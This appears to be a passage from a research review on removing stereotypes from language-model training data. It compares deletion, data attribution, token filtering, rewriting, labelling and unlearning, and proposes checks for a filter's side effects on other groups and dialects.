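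Before the swap, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed alone, so a comparison of one ordinary model with one treated model could have shown a large improvement, no change or a deterioration. Because the researchers could compare each copy with itself before and after the swap, they found an average fall from 0.423 to 0.261, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in a thousand. Given enough runs, researchers can therefore detect a real effect of changed data even when scores are very noisy.

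They also tested whether swapping pronouns from the start of pre-training worked better than adding the swapped text later. The average correlation was lower, at 0.192 against 0.256. They judged this difference by repeatedly redrawing the seeds and test items at random and recalculating the result. Redrawing only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which looks like strong evidence, but redrawing the items as well gave 0.132, which is weak. A study of spillover that ran many seeds but ignored the small number of test items could overstate its evidence in the same way.

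Testing deletion would require at least three versions of the training text: the uncleaned text, one without the stereotyped sentences about men, and one without an equal number of randomly chosen sentences about men. Researchers would pre-train models on each version with the same random seeds, then measure stereotypes about every demographic group on two tests with separately written items.

The three readings predict different results:

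- If the shifts are training noise, the score for Black people will rise with some seeds and fall with others, and the average change will be close to zero.
- If the tests are at fault, the change may be consistent across seeds but will disappear or reverse on the second test, or depend on a handful of flawed items.
- If deleting stereotypes about men really strengthens stereotypes about Black people, the average will rise on both tests, and rise more than it does after the random deletion.

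If the score rose equally after both deletions, the cause would be the loss of text about men in general rather than the loss of stereotypes. Researchers could then look for the sentences responsible using data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples.

The number of runs depends on how noisy the score is. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of δ points between two versions, researchers need about

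runs per version = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

Detecting a two-point shift in StereoSet's race score, which has a standard deviation of 1.10, takes about five runs. The religion score has a standard deviation of 2.74 and needs about 30. Aribandi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 8.0 for religion on CrowS-Pairs, which would require about 250 runs, and writing a longer test would be a better use of the money. Using the same seeds for every version could reduce these numbers if models with the same seed turn out alike. Zheng and colleagues trained their models on a single consumer graphics card, so five or even 30 runs should be affordable for a model the size of TinyBERT.

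## Predicting what a deletion will do

Zheng and colleagues describe the spillover in their experiments as unpredictable. That could mean that nobody can foresee what a deletion will do, or only that nobody has yet worked it out. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two by splitting the error of any forecast about a retrained model:

expected squared error = (forecast − average result)² + variance between runs

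A better method can shrink the first part, but the second comes from the random seed, and knowing more about the data can't remove it. For StereoSet's noisy religion score, even a perfect forecast of the average would typically miss a single new run by almost three points. If engineers fix the seed and the order of the data, this variance disappears, and a deletion has one definite effect on that model, which data attribution methods try to calculate.

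### Retraining without an example

The simplest method is to delete one example, retrain the model and compare it with the original. Researchers call the difference the *leave-one-out effect*. Measuring it for each of n examples takes n + 1 training runs, and repeating them to reduce noise multiplies that number. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), halving the error in the estimate for one example takes about four times as many runs. In the experiments for *LoRIF* (2026), researchers trained GPT-2 small 2,550 times to measure 50 single deletions from a collection of only 1,024 text sequences.

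### Estimating the effect without retraining

An *influence function* estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, ℓ(z) for its loss on training example z, and f for the behaviour of interest, such as a bias score. Deleting z from n examples changes f by about

(1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

The last term, ∇ℓ(z), measures how training on z shifts the parameters. H is the curvature of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. ∇f measures how much the behaviour changes when the parameters move.

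Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its estimate of how often a nurse is "she". It learns from ten sentences, eight with "she" (z = 1) and two with "he" (z = 0), and its loss on each is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.8. For a "she" sentence, ∇ℓ is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. H is 1, and ∇f is also 1 because the behaviour of interest is θ itself. The formula predicts that deleting one "she" sentence will change θ by −0.2 / 10 = −0.02, to 0.78. Retraining on the other nine gives θ = 7/9, or about 0.778.

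The formula is harder to apply to real models. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the Hessian H would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so methods such as TRAK and EK-FAC use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks.

*Datamodels* approach the problem as a regression. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record how each behaves, and fit a weight τ to every example so that

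predicted behaviour = sum of τ over the examples included

To predict a deletion's effect, researchers leave the deleted examples' weights out of the sum. TRAK estimates these weights from gradients (terms like ∇ℓ above), which requires training far fewer models.

### Why single deletions do not add up

Both methods usually predict the effect of deleting a set by adding up the predicted effects of deleting each member. In the nurse example, this works for one sentence but fails for six.

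| "She" sentences deleted | θ forecast by adding single effects | θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

Each deletion gives each remaining sentence more weight, so later deletions have larger effects. The bias can also reverse. Deleting six sentences makes this model neutral, and deleting a seventh biases it towards "he".

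Repetition causes a different error. If a model learns the same association from 50 documents, deleting any one of them may change nothing, because the other 49 remain. Adding up those individual effects would then predict that deleting all 50 changes nothing, when it could remove the association.

Heo, Yun and colleagues add a correction to the summed influences for every pair of examples in the set, based on whether the two push the model in similar directions (*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, 2026). They tested it on six combinations of dataset and small model, choosing groups of similar examples because the effects of deleting these are the hardest to forecast. The rank correlation between summed influences and the results of retraining ranged from strong to almost zero. The correction improved it in all six cases, by up to 0.67. A filter for stereotypes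 about one group also deletes a set of similar examples, so summing their influences is likely to be unreliable.

### Tracing a gender stereotype to newspaper articles

The best evidence for targeted deletion comes from *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, used influence functions to estimate how much each document contributed to the link between men and science. For each science or arts word, they took its average similarity to male words minus its average similarity to female words. The bias score is then

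(average for science words − average for arts words) / standard deviation over all these words

A score of zero means no gender difference. Embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles scored 1.14.

Random variation between training runs hid the effect of any single article, so the researchers deleted sets of articles and retrained several times. Their forecasts closely matched the results for two bias measures on both the *Times* and the Simple English Wikipedia (r² of at least 0.985 in every case). Deleting the 0.07% of *Times* articles with the largest estimated contribution reversed the bias. Of 36 randomly chosen sets, only 2 changed a score significantly when deleted.

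Most of the articles that increased the bias were neither hateful nor false. They included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. A toxicity classifier would not flag them, nor would most stereotype detectors. An article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy was among those that reduced the bias most, but a filter that misclassifies discussions of stereotypes might delete it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, so a search for those words would miss them.

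Targeted deletion can work by removing very little data, but here it would remove accurate reporting. Part of the improvement may come from a weakness in the test. Many of the influential articles contained "hers" or words about astronomy, the rarest in their lists, and a few documents can greatly change a rare word's embedding. When the researchers deleted 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the collection, the score in word2vec, a different kind of embedding, fell from 1.35 to 0.11. The effect is therefore not limited to one training method, but the test used the same words, so this result may have the same weakness.

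### Deleting examples from a classifier's data

*Removing biased data to improve fairness and accuracy* (Verma, Ernst and Just, 2021) applies the same idea to tables of past decisions. Its first example is an invented table of seven loan applications. The test used 700 pairs of applicants who differed only in race, and a model trained on the table treated the two applicants differently in 26% of the pairs. Influence functions ranked the refusal of a Black applicant with a high income as the row most responsible for this, and deleting it reduced the number of such pairs to one (0.14%). The next row in the ranking was a loan granted to a Black applicant, and deleting that row as well raised the figure to 16%.

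Because the ranking can go wrong so quickly, their method deletes 1% of the data at a time, retrains, and stops when discrimination no longer falls. They ran eight experiments on six real datasets, covering income, credit, exam results, reoffending and salaries. With the best of 240 settings, the average share of pairs treated differently fell from 4.7% to zero. Removing the column for race or sex achieved the same, since the two applicants in a pair then look identical. When the researchers also allowed small differences in the applicants' other details, deletion reduced the share from 5.6% to 0.65%, and removing the column reduced it to 1.2%.

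In the stricter comparison, average accuracy rose from 81% to 87%. But the researchers had also removed from the test data the decisions their method flagged. This favours models trained without such decisions, so the result doesn't show that accuracy would rise on all applicants.

In *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (2023), Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues combined deletion with new examples. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognise sexist or toxic text in three collections of about 17,000, 125,000 and 160,000 items. For each item, they made a copy with the gender words swapped and scored the copy by how much the swap changed the model's output. They kept 30% to 50% of the originals and added up to half of the copies, choosing those with the highest scores.

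The resulting models were fairer than models trained on all the originals and all the copies, and they used at most half as much data. AUC fell by no more than 3% compared with an untreated model. But the researchers dropped originals at random, not because they contained stereotypes, so the experiment is mainly evidence for choosing carefully what to add.

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) offer a stronger case for choosing what to delete. They looked for training examples that lowered a classifier's *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. In CelebA-Age, a set of photographs labelled "old" or "young", old men and young women are overrepresented, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut and misclassify old women and young men.

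D3M uses TRAK to estimate how each training example affects accuracy on each group. It averages these effects, giving more weight to groups where the model does badly, and deletes every example whose average is negative.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Worst-group accuracy before | After D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | Whether a person is old or young | 56.7% | 75.6% |
| CelebA-Blond | Whether a person is blond | 45.9% | 90.0% |
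| Waterbirds | Whether a bird is a land or water bird | 57.9% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences are logically related | 67.2% | 76.0% |

For CelebA-Age, D3M deleted about 10,000 of 50,000 photographs, whereas making the groups equal in size would have required deleting 30,000. A fifth of the data is still a large loss, but many of the photographs in the most harmful categories were mislabelled. For example, platinum blond hair was labelled as grey.

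Deleting the five most harmful categories outright, including everyone labelled both "young" and grey-haired, raised worst-group accuracy only to 68.4%. This is evidence against broad rules such as blocklists, since deleting even categories chosen with the help of attribution worked less well than deleting individually chosen examples.

*DIVINE* (2021) reports a similar result for COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. Deleting 10% of the records reduced unfairness by almost 70% and accuracy by 2%, though both figures come from the training data.

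### One person's record and another person's decision

Individual outcomes can change even when group averages don't. Suppose a bank deletes one old loan record and retrains its model. The approval rate stays the same for every group, but the model now rejects one applicant it would have approved and approves another it would have rejected, though neither has any connection to the deleted record.

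Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson named this problem in their 2021 paper *Leave-one-out Unfairness*. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) describes their concern as how stable a model is when one training example is added or removed. If the model is unstable, a person's outcome depends on whether a stranger's record was in the training data.

The problem complicates the case for small, targeted deletions, because a small deletion does not guarantee small side effects. Adding a record can also have this effect, and a new random seed can change individual decisions even when the data stay the same. An engineer who wants to know which decisions changed because of a deletion would have to compare several models retrained with the record to several retrained without it.

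### How well attribution works on language models

Ilyas and Engstrom obtained the most accurate forecasts. Their method, MAGIC, calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of training, with the seed and data order fixed. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, on instructions and answers, then repeated this with different random 1% subsets of the data deleted. MAGIC's forecasts of the loss had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual loss, while two established methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than guessing.

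This is good evidence that the effects of small deletions are predictable in principle. However, the experiment covered only further training, and its deletions were random, so it did not test removing sets of similar examples, as a stereotype filter would. In all the experiments, including those on GPT-2 and an image classifier, the predictions became less accurate as the deletions grew towards 20%. C4's blocklist deleted about 20% of the text, and DeepMind's strictest filter deleted far more.

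MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model for each quantity it forecasts. That quantity could be an average over all test items about one group, so forecasts for six groups would take about as much compute as 18 to 30 training runs. An engineer considering one deletion would do better to make it and retrain a few times. MAGIC would be worth using to compare hundreds of possible deletions, because forecasting the same quantity for another deletion takes almost no extra compute.

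The method also needs a measure that changes smoothly, but a stereotype score jumps whenever the model's preference on an item switches. One substitute is the difference between the log-probabilities of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped wordings. Yahia and colleagues used it to trace bias to a model's internal activations, though not to training documents.

Pre-training is a harder test. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the text that should have taught them particular facts. For each fact that the model trained on all the text had learned from Wikipedia, they deleted every sentence that contained both of the names in the fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland" for the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also deleted the sentences that mentioned it without the other.

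The full model answered correctly on 20.5% of the 3,221 facts tested, or about 660. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, or about 103 facts, which implies that the filtered model also got around 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong. The researchers attribute such gains to interference between answers. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, the model can answer "Prague" when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic.

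This is a kind of spillover between facts rather than social groups. The researchers trained one model per setting, so chance probably explains some of the changes. Even so, enough facts survived to suggest that deleting the sentences that state a stereotype may not remove it from the model.

Sindlinger and colleagues then took the facts that had disappeared and checked whether influence functions could find the deleted sentences. Of the ten sentences ranked most influential for each fact, at most 26% named both things the fact connects when the model had trained on Wikipedia, and at most 35% when it had trained on another collection. Most of the rest named only one. Influence functions did much better on one grammatical pattern ("there are few cars"), which appeared in up to 86% of the top ten sentences. They warn that relying on these methods could lead people to delete the wrong data.

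The documents that taught a model something are harder to find when many of them teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, further trained a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When each fact appeared in one document, the attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents, and another method, EK-FAC, found 70%. When each fact appeared in 50, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Standard methods average over a whole document, so the few words that matter have little effect on its score. Scoring only the most influential words and changing the loss formula raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. A stereotype that recurs in thousands of differently worded documents is presumably harder to trace than a fact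 stated in 50.

Few researchers check their attribution rankings by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test of this kind with planted errors, such as a false claim that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. Deleting the ten examples that attribution ranked highest for each item reduced the false answers more than deleting those chosen by simpler search methods. The retraining check in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) covered only four pieces of generated text.

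No published study appears to have used attribution to forecast spillover between social groups. The side effects that Zheng and colleagues observed were not predicted, but it is too early to call them unpredictable.

### From classifiers to generated text

D3M comes close to forecasting spillover, since it estimates how each training example affects every group on a list. But this is easier for a classifier of old and young faces than for a language model. The classifier has only two possible answers, each photograph has a label to check them against, and the engineers know which shortcut the model is taking. A language model asked for a story about a nurse can produce countless acceptable texts, and a stereotype may lie in the plot, the adjectives or who gets to speak. To use attribution, engineers must first reduce the stereotyping in these texts to a number. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs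 provide one, but their scores are flawed, so a method can forecast them accurately and still be wrong about how a deletion will affect stereotyping.

The causes of a stereotyped output may also be more spread out in larger datasets. Much of the harm in CelebA-Age came from a limited set of photographs, many of them mislabelled, and deletion can remove those photographs. The link between men and science in the *New York Times* came partly from accurate articles about a profession with few women. In a web-scale collection, such a link could rest on millions of documents, each with an effect too small to measure.

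Methods that work on small classifiers can also fail on larger language models. Heo and colleagues used influence functions to choose the most useful 5% of about 270,000 examples for further training of Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing examples by adding up their individual influences gave an average score of 57.3 on seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from random selection. With the correction for pairs, the average rose to 66.9. They were selecting data to improve ability, not to reduce bias, but an engineer who deletes the individually most influential sentences would also be assuming that individual influences add up.

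A forecast also covers only the groups someone thought to include. Jain and colleagues developed a version of D3M that looks for neglected groups by finding test items whose predictions depend on unusual parts of the training data. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA-Age to 76.0% without group labels. A similar search might reveal which groups a language model learns about from the text a filter would delete. Researchers could test this search on models as small as TinyBERT, where retraining takes so little compute that they could check every forecast.

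## Alternatives to deletion and checks on it

Engineers who can't predict what a deletion will do have other ways to weaken a stereotype. They can reweight the remaining examples, swap group names or choose individual deletions with D3M. They can also delete single words instead of documents, rewrite or label the offending text, or train the finished model to unlearn the association. Most of these methods still need a classifier to find the text, so its errors about dialects and group names can do damage.

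### Deleting words instead of documents

A *token filter* deletes only the tokens it flags, whereas C4's blocklist deleted a whole document for one listed word. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a token filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, but they targeted medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, rather than stereotypes.

Their classifier estimates how likely each token is to be medical in its context, since "virus" can also appear in a passage about computers. They treated the flagged tokens in one of two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still receives these tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces them with a placeholder in the text. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the same educational web pages after deleting whole medical documents.

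Token filtering did less damage to unrelated abilities than document filtering did. In models with 521 million parameters, across deletion rates from 3% to 50% of tokens, token filtering consistently harmed prediction of biology papers less for the same harm to prediction of medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, both kinds of filter brought scores on two medical exams down to about chance, and neither noticeably lowered scores in the humanities or in sciences other than biology, the subject closest to medicine, where token filtering lowered scores slightly. Token filtering also removed far more medical ability. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute after token removal, and about 1/30 after document filtering.

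The filtered models still answered questions about medicine, and one answer incorrectly began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A model trained without data on a topic may therefore produce false claims about it, which would be a poor result if the topic were a religion or a minority group.

The method probably would not work as well on stereotypes. A word such as "catheter" is medical almost wherever it appears, but no single word in "women make natural nurses" is a stereotype. Deleting "nurses" leaves most of the thought in place, and deleting every word is the same as applying the sentence filter that Zheng and colleagues tested. Rathi and Radford similarly note that toxic text consists largely of words that also appear elsewhere in a model's training data. They also found that a poor classifier can still make an effective filter if engineers lower its threshold, but lowering it is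 risky for social groups whose text the classifier misjudges.

### Rewriting the text or adding a warning

Arnett and colleagues designed an alternative to deletion for historical books and newspapers, where deletion would waste scarce text. A classifier scores each text from 0 to 3 separately for racism, sexism, religious bias, bias against disabled people, and violence. Texts with low totals stay as they are. If the total is 4 to 6, or a text scores 3 in one category and 0 in the others, Llama 3.1 writes a warning that explains why the content may be harmful. If the total is 7 or more, Llama 3.1 rewrites the text, with instructions to keep the original style and tone.

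These thresholds suit hateful text better than stereotypes. A text that clearly states a stereotype about women, but without aggression, scores 2 for sexism. If it has no other faults, it gets neither a warning nor a rewrite. Rewriting requires a total of 7, so a text must score in at least three categories. Rewriting can also misrepresent the original text. When a passage contained nothing except a toxic belief, Llama 3.1 reversed its message, so a model trained on the rewrite could learn that a nineteenth-century author held the opposite view. The paper doesn't report training a language model on the altered text, so the effect of these changes on stereotypes is unknown.

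In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did train such models, with 1.7 billion parameters. They targeted harmful content in general, including discrimination. They measured how often the models went along with harmful requests after further training on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
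| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The above plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Deletion alone made the result worse, and adding rewritten text improved it by more than deletion had worsened it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result. Under ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before any safety training. Models that switched to a mixture with rewritten text after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. The safe-only model answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, against 12.7% for the model that had the rewritten text from the start. None of the paper's four main settings used unaltered text, so this comparison favours rewriting over deletion but doesn't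 show that deletion is worse than doing nothing.

Rewriting can reduce coverage too. Maini and colleagues give an example based on a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page mentions Black victims, but the opening of the rewritten version omits the place, the date and the word "Black", and has a parent tell a child about "people who are different from us". A team that measured only the removal rate would count this text as kept. To detect the loss, it would have to compare names, places and group words before and after rewriting.

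### Labelling text as good or bad

Engineers can also keep the text and label the parts the model should not imitate. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a toxicity classifier to score every sentence in a collection of 3.3 billion tokens. They put a "good" marker before sentences with low enough toxicity scores and a different marker before the rest, so the model learned to predict both kinds of text and to associate each with its marker. To get inoffensive text, a user starts the prompt with the "good" marker.

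In models with 124 million parameters, labelling lowered the average toxicity score of unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but it lowered accuracy on the LAMBADA reading test, whereas labelling slightly raised it. Korbak and colleagues also labelled lines of program code by whether they followed a style guide, which is closer to a quality label. On this task, filtering prevented more faults than labelling did, but it reduced general ability more.

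The labelled models wrote less varied text. They also remained open to attack, with toxicity rising throughout ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that would elicit it. Labelling may also hide a bias that deletion would make visible in the data. If the classifier gives harmless sentences in African American English (AAE) the "bad" marker, the model still learns the dialect but avoids writing it when it starts from the "good" marker. Its loss on AAE could look normal even if its answers to users never contained the dialect.

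Later work also uses the labels to steer what the finished model writes. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through harmful passages. As the model writes, a search program compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to that marker. Combined with the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons, this cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded to about 8%. When the researchers introduced the marker only after pre-training, the figure was about 30%. Sam and colleagues found that the search worked best when the markers were present from the start of pre-training, though the models then refused slightly more harmless requests.

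### Unlearning a stereotype after training

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to lose something it has learned. Engineers supply sentences to forget, and the training adjusts the model to make those sentences less likely. A penalty limits how much the model's predictions change on other text.

Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026), in *WarBias*, tried this on stereotypes about Ukrainian veterans and people displaced within Ukraine. Their 1,007 test items each contain a stereotype, a sentence that counters it, and an unrelated sentence about the same group. Longer sentences are less probable whatever they express, so the researchers compared each sentence with a copy that replaces the group's name with a neutral word such as "people":

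δ(sentence) = log P(sentence) − log P(neutral copy)

The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which δ is higher for the stereotype than for the counter-stereotype. The researchers applied two unlearning methods to six models, separately for each group and each language (Ukrainian and English), which produced 48 *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour. They then tested the adapters on claims that were not used in the unlearning.

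The score fell in 46 of the 48 cases, and 35 of the falls were statistically significant. But Makovska and colleagues report that most Ukrainian adapters overshot, typically to scores between 20 and 35, so those models preferred the counter-stereotype.

| Model and group | Before | BiasUnlearn | WGA+KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, veterans | 77.5 | 26.6 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, displaced people | 75.9 | 74.5 | 70.0 |
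| MamayLM 27B, displaced people | 54.3 | 16.4 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, displaced people | 41.1 | 27.3 | 39.9 |

Llama 3.1 already leaned against the stereotype, and unlearning pushed it further the same way. Neither method appears to have a built-in way to stop at 50, the neutral score. The overall result looks worse when measured by distance from neutral than by the 46 falls in score. In the paper's figures, the score ended further from 50 than it began in 35 of the 48 cases: 15 of 24 in Ukrainian and 20 of 24 in English, where many models had started near balance.

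Answers to questions hardly changed. The researchers asked, for example, which of two tenants had damaged the furniture when the text gave no way to tell. In 46 of the 48 cases, bias in the answers moved by at most 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. A large change in which sentence a model assigns a higher probability may therefore make little difference to what users see. Stopping the training once the score on a separate set of items reaches 50 might prevent the overshoot, but it wouldn't make the change carry over to answers. The researchers also tested each adapter only on its own group, so they didn't measure spillover to other groups.

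Unlearning may not last either. Rathi and Radford further trained their largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. A model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to catch up as one that had unlearned medicine, and a model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much.

### Checking a filter before using it

A team that still prefers deletion can check for most of its side effects in advance. Researchers have carried out each necessary step for some filter or related method, but nobody appears to have carried out all of them for a single filter.

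| Step | Who has done it |
|---|---|
| Publish removal rates by group | Dodge and colleagues |
| Read a sample of the deleted text | Dodge and colleagues, Stranisci and colleagues |
| Train a control model on unfiltered text | Welbl and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues |
| Repeat the training with several seeds | *The MultiBERTs*, for swapped pronouns |
| Measure groups the filter did not target | Zheng and colleagues |
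| Measure dialects | Welbl and colleagues, *Dolma* |
| Test recognition as well as output | Longpre and colleagues |

Suppose a team wants to delete every sentence that a detector flags as stereotyping women. It first runs the detector on a sample without deleting anything and counts the flagged sentences by group. Then two people read, say, 200 flagged sentences from each group and decide which were acceptable.

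| Sentences | Number | Removal rate | Acceptable among those flagged | Acceptable text lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning women | 100,000 | 4.0% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Mentioning men | 150,000 | 1.0% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Mentioning Muslims | 5,000 | 8.0% | 60% | 4.8% |
| From interviews in AAE | 10,000 | 3.0% | 80% | 2.4% |

The last column is the removal rate multiplied by the acceptable share. By this measure, the filter removes four times as much acceptable text about Muslims as about women, although it does not target Muslims. If the readers find that the detector flags news reports about headscarf laws, the team could add harmless examples of such reports to the detector's training data, as Dixon and colleagues did for identity words, and count again. With 200 sentences per row, the 60% could be anywhere from 53% to 67%, which is precise enough for this decision. The readers should also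 check some unflagged sentences, because a low removal rate can mean that the detector misses most stereotypes.

Next, the team trains small models on three versions of the text: unfiltered, filtered, and with an equal amount of randomly chosen text deleted. If StereoSet's gender score varies between seeds as much as it did for Pythia, detecting a shift of two points takes about eight runs per version. The team should decide before training how large a loss it will accept. The averages might be:

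| | Unfiltered | Random deletion | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score, gender | 60.0 | 59.8 | 57.0 |
| Stereotype score, religion | 59.0 | 59.2 | 59.5 |
| Loss on AAE | 4.20 | 4.21 | 4.26 |
| AUC for recognising stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The filter lowers the gender score by 2.8 points more than random deletion does, so it works on its target. The small rise in the religion score means little, because that score is noisier and eight runs are only enough to reliably detect shifts of about four points. The filter also raises the loss on AAE by 0.05 more than random deletion does, which increases perplexity by about 5%, and the model becomes worse at recognising stereotypes. A team building a story generator might accept those drawbacks, but a team building a moderation tool should try labelling the sentences instead.

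A check over several seeds needs a separate training run for each seed. Sam and colleagues report results over five seeds for ordinary text generation, but the seeds appear to vary only how answers are sampled, because the results from their search method have no such variation. Repeating the sampling does not measure how much the results would differ after a second training run.

*Dolma* checked its toxicity classifier for dialect bias by running it on Reddit comments from forums about particular countries, assuming that most commenters lived there and that real toxicity was about equal everywhere. At every threshold, the share flagged differed by less than five percentage points between any two places, and the developers concluded that there was little or no bias. They called the method a "crude proxy", and it did not test AAE. The result can also mislead because a gap of under five points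 can be large in relative terms. A filter that removed 1% of one country's comments and 5% of another's would pass this check. Teams should therefore publish the rates themselves as well as the largest difference.

Maini and colleagues propose publishing a "data safety report card" with every dataset, showing how its safety scores are distributed and how often it contains phrases from various categories of harm. Adding removal rates by group would make the card useful for judging a filter's side effects.

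### Cost and the problem of labelling people

Training 24 extra models need not be too expensive for developers. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Twenty-four models of the size that Korbak and colleagues trained would take about 1% of the compute for one of the 1.7-billion-parameter models that Sam and colleagues trained, and a far smaller share of the compute for a leading commercial model. Two people reading 800 sentences each, at a minute per sentence, would need about 27 hours in total.

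Relying on small models is a more serious weakness. Rathi and Radford found that the effect of filtering grew with model size, so a small model may understate both the benefit and the damage. Training models of two or three sizes would show whether a gap widens with size, but it would take more compute.

The other objection is that measuring removal rates by group requires deciding who belongs to which group. Guessing an author's race or gender from their writing is intrusive and often wrong. Dialect classifiers are unreliable too, as Deas and colleagues found with the C4 dataset.

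*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched several text collections with a word list that separates inoffensive mentions of minority identities from possibly offensive ones. A team could count such mentions before and after filtering, without guessing which groups the authors belong to. These counts would not show how much of the text members of those groups wrote.

To check how a filter treats dialects, a team can test it on collections whose origin is already known. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the filters scored the transcripts higher than the lyrics or tweets, so a team that tested only transcripts would probably underestimate how much AAE its filter removes from the web. Dolma's developers tested their English-language filter on spoken and written English from nine countries, and at their chosen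 threshold it kept every document. However, Lucy and colleagues found that language filters gave ordinary web pages from Asia lower scores. Known collections are therefore a useful first test, but the team still needs to read some of the web pages its filter deletes.
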